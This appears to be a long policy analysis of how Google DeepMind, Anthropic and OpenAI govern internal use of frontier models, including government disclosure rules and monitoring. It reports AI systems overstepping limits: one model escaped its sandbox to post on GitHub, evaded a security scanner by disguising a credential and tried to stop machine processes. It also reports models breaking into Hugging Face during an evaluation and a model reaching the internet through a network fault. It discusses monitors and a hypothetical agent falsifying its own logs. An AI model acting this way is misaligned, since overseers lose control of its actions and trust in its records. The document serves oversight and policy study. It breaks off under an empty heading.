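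Because progress compounds, "twice" the pace means two years' improvement in one. If efficiency tripled each year in the baseline period, doubling the pace would produce a ninefold gain in a year, not a sixfold one. Suppose Google measures a ninefold gain. If the growth in its staff and experiments would have produced a threefold gain without AI, AI has doubled the pace, and the model has reached the level. If that growth would have produced a fourfold gain, Google is progressing only about 1.6 times as fast as it would have without AI (ln 9 / ln 4), and the model has not reached the level.

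The weak point is the estimate of what would have happened without AI. Google would have to publish enough data for others to debate that estimate, perhaps as figures relative to 2024 to avoid revealing its actual spending. Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could share, including how research spending is split between staff, experiments and AI agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help show whether extra AI labour could speed up a laboratory that is short of chips.

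Committing to such a test would have drawbacks for Google. AI might speed up work that the metric barely captures, such as preparing better training data. It might also improve models quickly on problems where results are easy to check but little elsewhere, and the company would then raise an alarm over a narrow advance. Competitors could learn from the published figures how fast Google was improving. Staff who wanted to avoid a safety case could choose the model size at which progress looked slowest. The test would also produce results late, since a year's progress takes a year to measure, and over shorter periods a single good idea could swing the result.

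A fixed threshold of two would also suggest that a speed-up of 1.9 times was safe, although the dangers of sabotage and weak oversight do not begin at two. Google could avoid this by counting a model as having reached the level whenever the measured pace passed the threshold, while still letting staff decide on other evidence that a model had reached it earlier. Google would then lose only the discretion to decide that a doubling was not substantial.

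## What must Google tell governments about models it uses internally?

Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits it to telling governments very little about models it uses internally. Version 3.1 has one short clause on this, and Google would rarely meet the clause's conditions if it followed the rest of the framework. California law goes further, and since January 2026 has required large AI developers to send state officials regular summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of models. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's rules mostly apply once a company puts a model on the European market.

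### The disclosure clause

Google DeepMind "aims to" share relevant information with "appropriate government authorities" if it has assessed that a model has reached a critical level, if the model poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and if sharing will help make frontier AI safer. Google itself judges whether these conditions are met. It sets no deadline, names no authority and does not promise to tell the public.

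The information Google says it may share includes:

- the characteristics of the model that bear on the risk
- the results of evaluations, with details of how the tests worked and how robust they were
- its plans for safeguards, and how it expects them to reduce the risk

Google can withhold any of this to protect confidentiality, security or proprietary information. The list leaves out the details that matter most for internal use: how staff use the model, how many copies they run, what has gone wrong and who approved the use. An official who knew only a model's test scores could not tell whether Google was using it to write marketing copy or to train the next Gemini.

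The word "unmitigated" limits the clause the most, because Google would be unlikely to describe a risk as unmitigated and material once its governance function had approved the high-risk internal use. So if Google follows its own procedure, the clause mostly covers models it isn't allowed to deploy, or cases where something has gone wrong.

| Situation | Would the clause apply? |
|---|---|
| A model at acceleration level 1 runs training experiments under an approved safety case | No, because Google has judged the risk acceptable |
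| Google cannot rule out that a model has reached automation level 1 | Probably not, because Google has not found that it has |
| A model at the stealth and situational awareness level builds security software | No, because this is only a tracked level |
| Staff catch an agent hiding a flaw in training code, but its model is below every level | No |
| Google finds that a model has reached acceleration level 1 while staff are already using it for research | Possibly, until Google approves a safety case |
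| Thieves steal the weights of a model at automation level 1 | Probably |

Waiting to tell governments until Google judges a risk unmitigated makes some sense for weapons and cyber attacks, where good safeguards can remove most of the danger and leave officials with nothing to do. It makes much less sense for runaway AI progress, because telling governments early is one of the few things that would reduce that danger.

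Google DeepMind has reasons to be cautious about sharing more, since a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities is itself worth stealing and many agencies have nobody qualified to read one. The clause is also a minimum, so Google DeepMind can share more than it promised, and it says elsewhere in the framework that it may involve governments in its decisions where appropriate. Even so, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability, and that criticism applies especially strongly here.

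### The case of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google has published one case in which it was unsure whether a model had reached a critical level. When it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had reached the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the time, a model reached that level if it could significantly help a poorly resourced group with scientific procedures in a way that substantially increased the group's ability to cause mass casualties.

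Eight experts from inside Google and seven from outside had worked through specific attack scenarios with the model. They estimated that it gave substantially more help than web searches at some stages of an attack. But its answers did not consistently get a user through all the hardest steps, and interim results from independent testers suggested that it had limitations similar to those of earlier models. Google decided that more study was needed. In the meantime it added safeguards, including filters on dangerous answers, monitoring of use and the power to disable accounts. Staff wrote a safety case, and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before the launch.

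By November 2025, Google DeepMind had concluded that Deep Think was below the level after all. It had rewritten the level's definition in September to cover low to medium resourced groups and "additional expected harm at severe scale", and it did not say whether its analysis used the old or new wording. The change could matter, because Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for these weapons under the new version of the framework, although Deep Think had reached the old threshold three months earlier.

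Google does not say in the model card, or in its announcement of the later finding, that it told any government, though it may have done so privately. The framework gave it no reason to. Version 2.0 had essentially the same disclosure clause, but Google had not found that Deep Think had reached the level, and it considered the risks it had identified to be mitigated. Either fact alone meant the clause did not apply.

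The framework's precaution for doubtful cases therefore covers safeguards but not informing governments, though officials might well want to hear about such cases while they still have time to run their own tests.

Governments could read the model card, like everyone else. Google withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse, which was sensible in a public document, but biosecurity officials would find those details the most useful. Google published the card only because it was releasing the model. If it had kept Deep Think for its staff, the public would probably have heard nothing.

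Gemini 4 Argon raised similar doubts in autumn 2026. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Google said it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical levels for cyber attacks and for weapons (because of its biological knowledge), and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Argon also falls outside the clause, because a model approaching a level has not reached it. This time Google gave a government early access, but through a separate voluntary arrangement.

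### California's quarterly summaries

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, imposes the clearest legal duty on internal use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its strictest parts apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Google's revenue is far above the threshold, and its largest models very likely exceed the computing threshold. Both thresholds apply whether or not the company releases the model.

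Such a developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports to the office in writing. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

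The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

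A model that sabotaged research to escape control could meet this definition. Geopolitical destabilisation and runaway progress, two of the dangers Google DeepMind identifies in automated research, probably could not, because they might involve no single incident or misbehaving model. Google could truthfully tell California that it had found no catastrophic risk even if its research was moving at twice its previous pace.

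California also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". That wording is close to the "large scale" test that Google DeepMind dropped in April 2026. If every Google employee used a model at automation level 1 for ordinary office work, this would be extensive use under California's law, but Google might not classify it as high-risk. The law lets the company decide what the review contains, so this difference does not put Google in breach, but Google still needs some approach to extensive use as well as high-risk use.

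If a large developer fails to follow its own framework, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for Google, but a finding that it had broken its own safety rules could hurt it much more by damaging its reputation.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's reporting form must cover whether the incident involved internal use.

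Most of the incidents on the law's list involve actual harm. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. But a developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, when the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This exception is the listed incident that bears most directly on internal use.

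If a research agent at Google switched off the logging of its own actions and wrote a false entry to cover the gap, Google would have to decide whether this was deception or a clumsy attempt to finish a job, and whether it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. If it was deception and did materially raise that risk, the 15-day reporting period would start when Google discovered the incident, whatever the model's capability level.

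The law reasonably excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out, since otherwise developers would have to report their own successful tests. But the exclusion is hard to apply in some cases. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* describes OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face's servers. An evaluation of hacking skills is not obviously designed to bring out deception of the developer, so if the same thing happened at Google, its lawyers could argue for or against reporting it.

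From 2027, the office must publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents. The public may learn how many incidents there were but not which company had them. The report does not include the summaries of risk from internal use.

### How far the European rules reach

The EU's AI Act covers internal use only in limited cases. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. A recital, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the act, adds that the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

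Google and a regulator could disagree about whether a model that writes Gemini's training code is "essential" to Gemini, which Google sells in Europe. Google could say that it built earlier versions of Gemini without such a model and could do so again, only more slowly. The regulator could answer that a company now depends on a model that writes most of its training code. The Apollo Research paper on internal deployment and the AI Act describes several readings of the law that would cover such use, along with the exemptions that count against them.

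Google's duties are clearer once a model is on the European market, because they then cover the model itself, including the copies that Google's staff use. Google has signed the code of practice that the EU published in July 2025, which gives developers a way to show that they comply with the act. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, Google gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time it places the model on the market, or shortly afterwards in some cases. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with a few exceptions.

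One duty in the act itself can apply earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10 to the power of 25 training operations, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs long in advance, the notice may come months before a launch. The Commission then knows that a very large model exists or soon will, but not what staff are doing with it. A developer that never meant to sell the model could also argue that the duty didn't apply.

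The code sets tighter deadlines for reporting serious incidents than California's law does. Developers must make a first report within two days of learning that a model was involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A serious breach includes the theft of a model's weights, or a model copying its own weights out of the company, even if no one is hurt. Google should therefore report the theft of a marketed Gemini model from its servers to the AI Office within five days, but it might never have to report the theft to California.

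The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Developers that sign the code publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive details.

### New York from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's model after amendments agreed with the legislature. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. The act also appears to require recurring summaries of risk from internal use, as California does. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

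For Google, the practical difference may be who receives the reports. A financial regulator has more experience than an emergency agency in examining reluctant companies, and the new office must publish yearly reports. How much the office asks for will depend on its staff and budget, and it has not yet received a report under the act.

| Rule | Who is told | What | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
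| Google's framework | "Appropriate" authorities, unnamed | Possibly model details, test results and safeguard plans | No deadline | Nothing promised |
| SB 53, internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Nothing |
| SB 53, incidents | The same office, or another authority if danger is imminent | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours | Anonymised yearly figures from 2027 |
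| EU act and code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Notice of very large models, risk reports, serious incidents | Two weeks for the notice; by market placement for the report; 2 to 15 days for incidents | Summaries, where necessary |
| RAISE Act | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Safety incidents, and apparently summaries of internal risk | 72 hours for incidents | Yearly reports by the office |

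### Voluntary access

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10 to the power of 26 operations to report to the Commerce Department on their training, security and safety tests. Because training such a model triggered the requirement, it would have covered models meant only for staff. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

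The US government now relies on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily in vetting their most powerful models before release. According to The Standard, it set up this process after briefly forcing Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models in June 2026. When Google announced Argon on 30 September, it said it was "actively engaged" in the process, The Indian Express reported. Although the process is legally voluntary, the action against Anthropic would have put some pressure on Google to take part.

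This arrangement covers models that the public cannot yet use, but not models that only staff will ever use, because a planned release triggers it. Google has not said when officials got access to Argon, so they may have had it before the company's own engineers did or well after.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a firmer version of the same idea in July 2026. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* describes his plan for an American standards body under federal oversight, similar to the one that regulates US stockbrokers. Laboratories would share their newest models with it 30 days before release, and it would test them for security, biological and other threats. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis would also encourage laboratories to vet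 key staff and keep their internal security up to standard, which is relevant to internal use. But the 30-day rule depends on a planned release, so it would not require Google to share a model it kept for its own researchers.

No law in Britain requires companies to share their models, but Google gave the government's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 before its launch in November 2025. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a closer partnership with the institute, centred on joint research and shared access to the company's models and data. The partnership can give British officials a good understanding of how Google's models behave, but it does not commit Google to telling them when its staff start using a new one.

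The broadest voluntary promise dates from May 2024, when Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, details that they could not publish. The promise isn't limited to released models, but it requires sharing only "as appropriate", which leaves each company to decide what to share and when.

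### Reporting on a finding or on a date

In the earlier example, researchers start using a model in January, and Google finds in October that it has reached acceleration level 1. Under the framework's clause, Google might tell a government in October at the earliest, and only if it judged that the risk was material and that sharing would help. If Google made no finding, it would have nothing to share.

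If Google reported to California every quarter, the state would receive summaries at the end of March, June and September, before the finding. These summaries would be due whether or not the company was worried. Officials could also compare each summary with the last and notice, for instance, that the section on research agents had grown from a paragraph to ten pages. The company wouldn't have to admit that anything was wrong to file a report, which would make it easier for staff to be candid.

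But California requires a summary of "any assessment" without saying how often a company must make one, so what Google must report may depend on when it chooses to assess its models. Google's framework sets no date for assessing a model that only staff use. If Google did not assess such a model's internal risks until October, the first three summaries could leave the model out and still comply. Google can also propose a reasonable reporting schedule longer than three months.

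Routine reports also become a formality. Lawyers learn what wording has passed before, and officials with 20 similar documents to read may skim the one that matters. A report that a company sends only when it finds something alarming is much more likely to get attention. Incidents also need to trigger their own reports, because governments should not have to wait for a summary at the end of June to learn that a model was caught deceiving its developers in early April.

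California's law sensibly uses both methods, but its weakness is that it doesn't link them. The state could fix this by requiring each quarterly summary to cover every model that staff had used for high-risk work since the previous summary, and to say when that use began and when the model was last assessed. Google would not have to disclose any test results that it doesn't already summarise. An official could then see, for example, that a model had been running experiments since January without being assessed, and ask Google about it.

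## How do other developers and outside proposals handle internal use?

Google requires approval before certain internal uses but makes no commitment to tell the public about them. Anthropic's executives decide when staff may start using a model, and the company publishes an account of the risk afterwards. OpenAI tightened its controls in 2026 after several of its models got around its limits, and it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff.

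Few other companies offer a useful comparison with Google DeepMind. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted 12 developers with published safety policies in December 2025. Only six listed AI doing AI research as a threat: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon.

### Anthropic reports after the decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every public model, as well as internal models if Anthropic has determined that their risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. The relevant risks are automated research and sabotage by AI systems that staff rely on heavily and that can access sensitive assets. The report must include any model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous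 research".

If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses much greater risks of this kind than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Google has no equivalent duty. Anthropic's 30 days start only when it makes the determination, so a slow judgement delays publication. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 5 July that covers its models as of 5 June, and staff start using a new model on 6 June. Without a determination, the public might not read about that model until the next report, which could come as late as January.

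Anthropic does not require a safety case or a finished report before staff start using a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. The next report must explain how the company decided to deploy any relevant internal model since the last one, and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This is weaker than Google's rule in that a bad decision may already have done harm by the time the report comes out, but stronger in that people outside the company can read the reasoning and object to it.

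The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, normally receive the report after approval. They must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk already created by other companies.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

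Anthropic's threshold resembles Google's two research levels but sets different conditions. Anthropic's automation condition is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google's is whether a model could replace "any team" at about the same cost. A model that did all of a company's research for four times what the staff cost would meet Anthropic's condition but probably not Google's. A model that could cheaply replace only one small team would not meet Anthropic's condition but might meet Google's, depending on what "any" means.

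Anthropic's speed threshold is a doubling in the rate of progress, measured against the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without significant help from AI. It needs only a plausible case that automation caused much of the doubling. In July 2026, Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if AI was preventing a slowdown. Google's wording has the same effect, so either company could come to depend on AI for most of its progress without crossing its speed threshold.

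In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Google's framework requires precautions in doubtful cases but does not require such a report.

### OpenAI adds a review at each stage

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

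According to METR's survey, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement. It has no separate category for stealth and situational awareness, whereas Google has a tracked level for them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the prominence the framework gives to misaligned models in internal use, but considers the safeguards against them inadequate. It also objects that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that safeguards work.

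OpenAI has since gone well beyond this text. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. By November, OpenAI had divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and that OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI therefore now checks a model before staff first use it for practical work, whereas Google has no such check unless the model has reached one of its framework's capability levels.

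Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that even before that point, every OpenAI research job that uses agents must be linked to an approved safety case. These safety cases may be much less thorough than an engineer in the nuclear industry would expect. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI described rigorous safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

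Until it does so, some of OpenAI's strictest rules on internal use exist mainly in blog posts, which it could replace without amending a framework. OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Google's commitments are easier to find because they are all in one framework, but they are less substantial.

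In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release, but that promise still doesn't cover models it keeps internal.

### The model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff

In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that when a limited group of staff used the model, it often kept looking for a way past barriers that would usually have made earlier models stop and report back.

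In one evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. Its instructions were to post results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the benchmark's rules called for a submission on the public code site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted its result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

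In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a credential so the scanner would not recognise it. The model told the user openly what it was doing. OpenAI points out that each step could look acceptable on its own, even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session, pauses it if necessary and alerts the user. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious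 circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account.

The pause and the new monitor were sensible, but the replay is modest evidence. OpenAI gave no numbers, drew the situations from failures it already knew about, and graded the severity itself. In one of the "low-severity" cases, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out.

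Later incidents fell outside what this fix covered. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs, and did not cover all training and other use of models with tools. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in September a model in training exploited a network fault to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

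### Would Google's procedure have caught it?

If Google had developed the long-running model, monitoring after internal use began would have been the step most likely to catch it, as it did at OpenAI. Google lists monitoring among its safeguards for research and misalignment risks, but the framework calls for those safeguards only when a model has reached one of its capability levels, and Google need not assess a model before staff use it. Google may monitor all its agents anyway, but the framework does not commit it to doing so.

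Red teaming was the step before use most likely to catch the problem. The model took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, so testers might have seen the problem if they had let it run for an afternoon, but would probably have missed it with short exercises. OpenAI's existing tests missed it. Google's stealth challenges might have missed it too, because they test for concealment and this model explained what it was doing.

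It is also uncertain whether the model would have reached a level that required red teaming. OpenAI's account doesn't show that the model had sped up AI progress as a whole or could replace a research team. The stealth level fits better, since the model got around a scanner, which is a form of basic oversight. But the best evidence of this ability came from the incidents themselves.

Google's procedure would have been more useful when OpenAI wanted to restore access. By then, it would have been hard to rule out that the model had reached the stealth level, so the procedure would have required a residual risk assessment and approval before the model could do high-risk work again. OpenAI did something similar on its own initiative by testing its new safeguards before it restored staff access.

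### Where Google is stricter and where it is looser

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check on internal use | A model at a research or stealth level, in a high-risk use | Risks well above those already reported, or large-scale autonomous research | Any move from research to internal deployment |
| Timing | Before the use begins | Publication within 30 days of the finding, or in the next regular report | Before the move |
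| Who decides | An unnamed governance function | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and Trust | A safety review, which may go to the Safety Advisory Group |
| What the public gets | No promise about models kept inside | Risk Reports, with redactions marked | Findings when a model comes out |
| Outsiders' role | "As needed" | Compulsory review in some cases | Four assessors in a pilot |

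Google is stricter than Anthropic about timing. Once a model has reached a relevant level, Google requires approval before a high-risk use, with no exception for a competitive race. Anthropic commits to delaying a model that passes its automated research threshold if Anthropic has a clear lead. The delay ends when Anthropic makes a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

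Another advantage of Google's framework is its stealth level. OpenAI's framework has no comparable level, although OpenAI's newer monitoring and safety reviews cover much of the same risk without depending on one.

Google's rules on disclosure to outsiders are looser than both companies', and its rules on cyber attacks are looser than OpenAI's. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities and began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical grade. Google's cyber level triggers no review of internal use. Google relies instead on ordinary employee controls, which would do little to stop an agent that attacks another system on its own.

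Google is also looser about training and testing. The Hugging Face and September incidents both happened before deployment, when Google requires no approval. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI restructured its research systems to keep frontier training off the live internet, but the model in the September incident got around the network isolation in place at the time.

### What outsiders have proposed

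Apollo Research's 2025 primer, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, limit who may use a model and for what, set up bodies to oversee these decisions, and share information with governments. METR has argued that models can be dangerous before release, which supports testing them earlier.

OpenAI's experience supports testing models before internal use, but it also shows that a company should stay cautious after a model passes. A better rule would combine the tests with a small, monitored rollout and give more staff access only after the company had reviewed the results. This would cause Google little inconvenience in the first weeks, when few people need the model.

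Limits on use are harder to enforce on senior staff. Anthropic recommends that every developer with a model past the automated research threshold have an internal usage policy, with controls that even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers cannot easily get around. It does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally. The recommendation addresses misuse by a company's own leaders, which Google's rule leaves out. A governance function that answers to those leaders may be unable to stop them.

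Anthropic proposes that outside bodies eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. GovAI's commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a smaller request, that Google publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

OpenAI is testing a form of outside oversight. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who will work with the company's internal systems. Apollo's part is the most relevant to internal use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months examining, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's intentions during internal use and whether monitors would notice. Apollo will publish two reports.

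The other assessments are narrower. METR had proposed a broad survey but will instead look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire's researchers, who study what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own staff, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work.

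Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give assessors access like an employee's, but they have no access to Slack and can speak to only some staff. thezvi notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also consider the terms a retreat from the pledge. They have a grievance, but they worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and know how OpenAI deals with outsiders. Despite the limits on access, Apollo will examine records of internal use that nobody outside OpenAI could otherwise see.

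The proposal to notify governments has advanced furthest in law, through California's requirement for summaries of risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues address the remaining question of what developers should disclose about internal use.

### Cost, delay, secrecy and false alarms

The best public estimate comes from OpenAI, which estimated in August that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work, with large variations between types of work. If a company monitored agents that used 30 per cent of its computing power, monitoring would therefore add 6 per cent to the total. That is a lot for a laboratory short of chips, but Google's rule covers only high-risk uses, where successful sabotage could cause losses far greater than the cost of monitoring.

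Delay affects safety research as well as ordinary research. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused work across its research clusters and reported great cost and delays, with many Astra jobs still on hold weeks later. Anthropic argues more broadly that a careful developer that pauses alone could lose its ability to do safety research while careless rivals set the pace. OpenAI partly addressed the delay to safety research by moving safety and alignment work into its newly secured systems first. Much of the delay came from building controls in a hurry after an incident, so a company with controls ready would lose less time.

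A company can reasonably object to publishing everything, since a full account of its defences would help attackers. Anthropic therefore gives different readers different versions of its report. At least 200 employees see the whole report, outside reviewers see nearly all of it, and the public version discloses that each redaction exists. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may say how a redaction limits its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Google could adopt any of these arrangements without revealing more than its competitors do.

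False alarms are the problem most likely to undermine a good monitoring system. Suppose staff run 10,000 agent sessions a day, one of which is a real attempt to evade controls, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Staff would receive about 100 false alarms a day, and checking them at half an hour each would take about 50 hours of work.

OpenAI reduces the human review load by running lightweight detectors on everything and passing suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If those investigators dismissed 95 per cent of the false alarms, only about five would reach a person each day, but the investigators might also dismiss the real one.

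It also matters who decides when an alarm is ambiguous. In the system OpenAI described in July, the user could review a paused session and choose to continue it, even though the user is the person who most wants the task finished. For the most serious alerts in the August system, OpenAI instead notifies its safety, security and research teams, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is the better default for an agent working on training code, because a mistaken pause delays the work, while a missed flaw may end up in the next model.

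## How could outsiders know whether Google applies its rule?

Outsiders cannot yet confirm that Google has reviewed an internal use under its framework, or show that it skipped a required review. Google has not published such a review. It may never have needed one, because it has not announced that any model has reached a research level or the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. But outsiders would see the same thing if staff had overlooked the rule.

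Google should be able to tell from its own records whether it applies the rule. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind reviews the framework at least once a year and, as part of that review, assesses whether the company has followed it. The assessment may draw on a "record of adherence" and goes to Google's corporate governance bodies. The first one under version 3.1 should come by April 2027. Google DeepMind does not promise to publish any of the assessment, so outsiders have to rely on other sources.

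### What the model cards leave out

Google DeepMind publishes a model card, a short account of how it built and tested a model, for most of its releases, and a longer framework report for a few. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a current card, gives a verdict on every tracked and critical level. The company found that the model could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a whole research project without human help, so it reached neither AI research level. The card does not mention a review of internal use, which a model that has reached no level does not need. It also does not give the date when Google's staff began using the model or list what they used it for.

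The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same gap. Google DeepMind refers readers to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, published three months earlier, for more detail on its tests and safeguards. The company judged Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash by comparing them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so anyone checking a model from July 2026 ends up reading about one from November 2025. In late July, the Gemini 3 Pro report was the only safety report on Google DeepMind's framework page. The company has since issued reports on Gemini 3.7 and Gemini 4 Argon.

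Relying on an older model's results is reasonable for tests of ability if the two models are very similar, but it does not work for internal use. Two nearly identical models may do quite different jobs inside Google, and a model that drafts documents poses much less risk than one that rewrites training code.

The Gemini 3 Pro report touches on internal use and includes outside testers' verdict on sabotage. But that verdict is about the model, so readers cannot tell from it whether anyone at Google assessed and approved a particular use. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) finds a similar problem in companies' safety documents generally, because the evidence that matters most to a decision can stay inside the company.

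### When the cards appear

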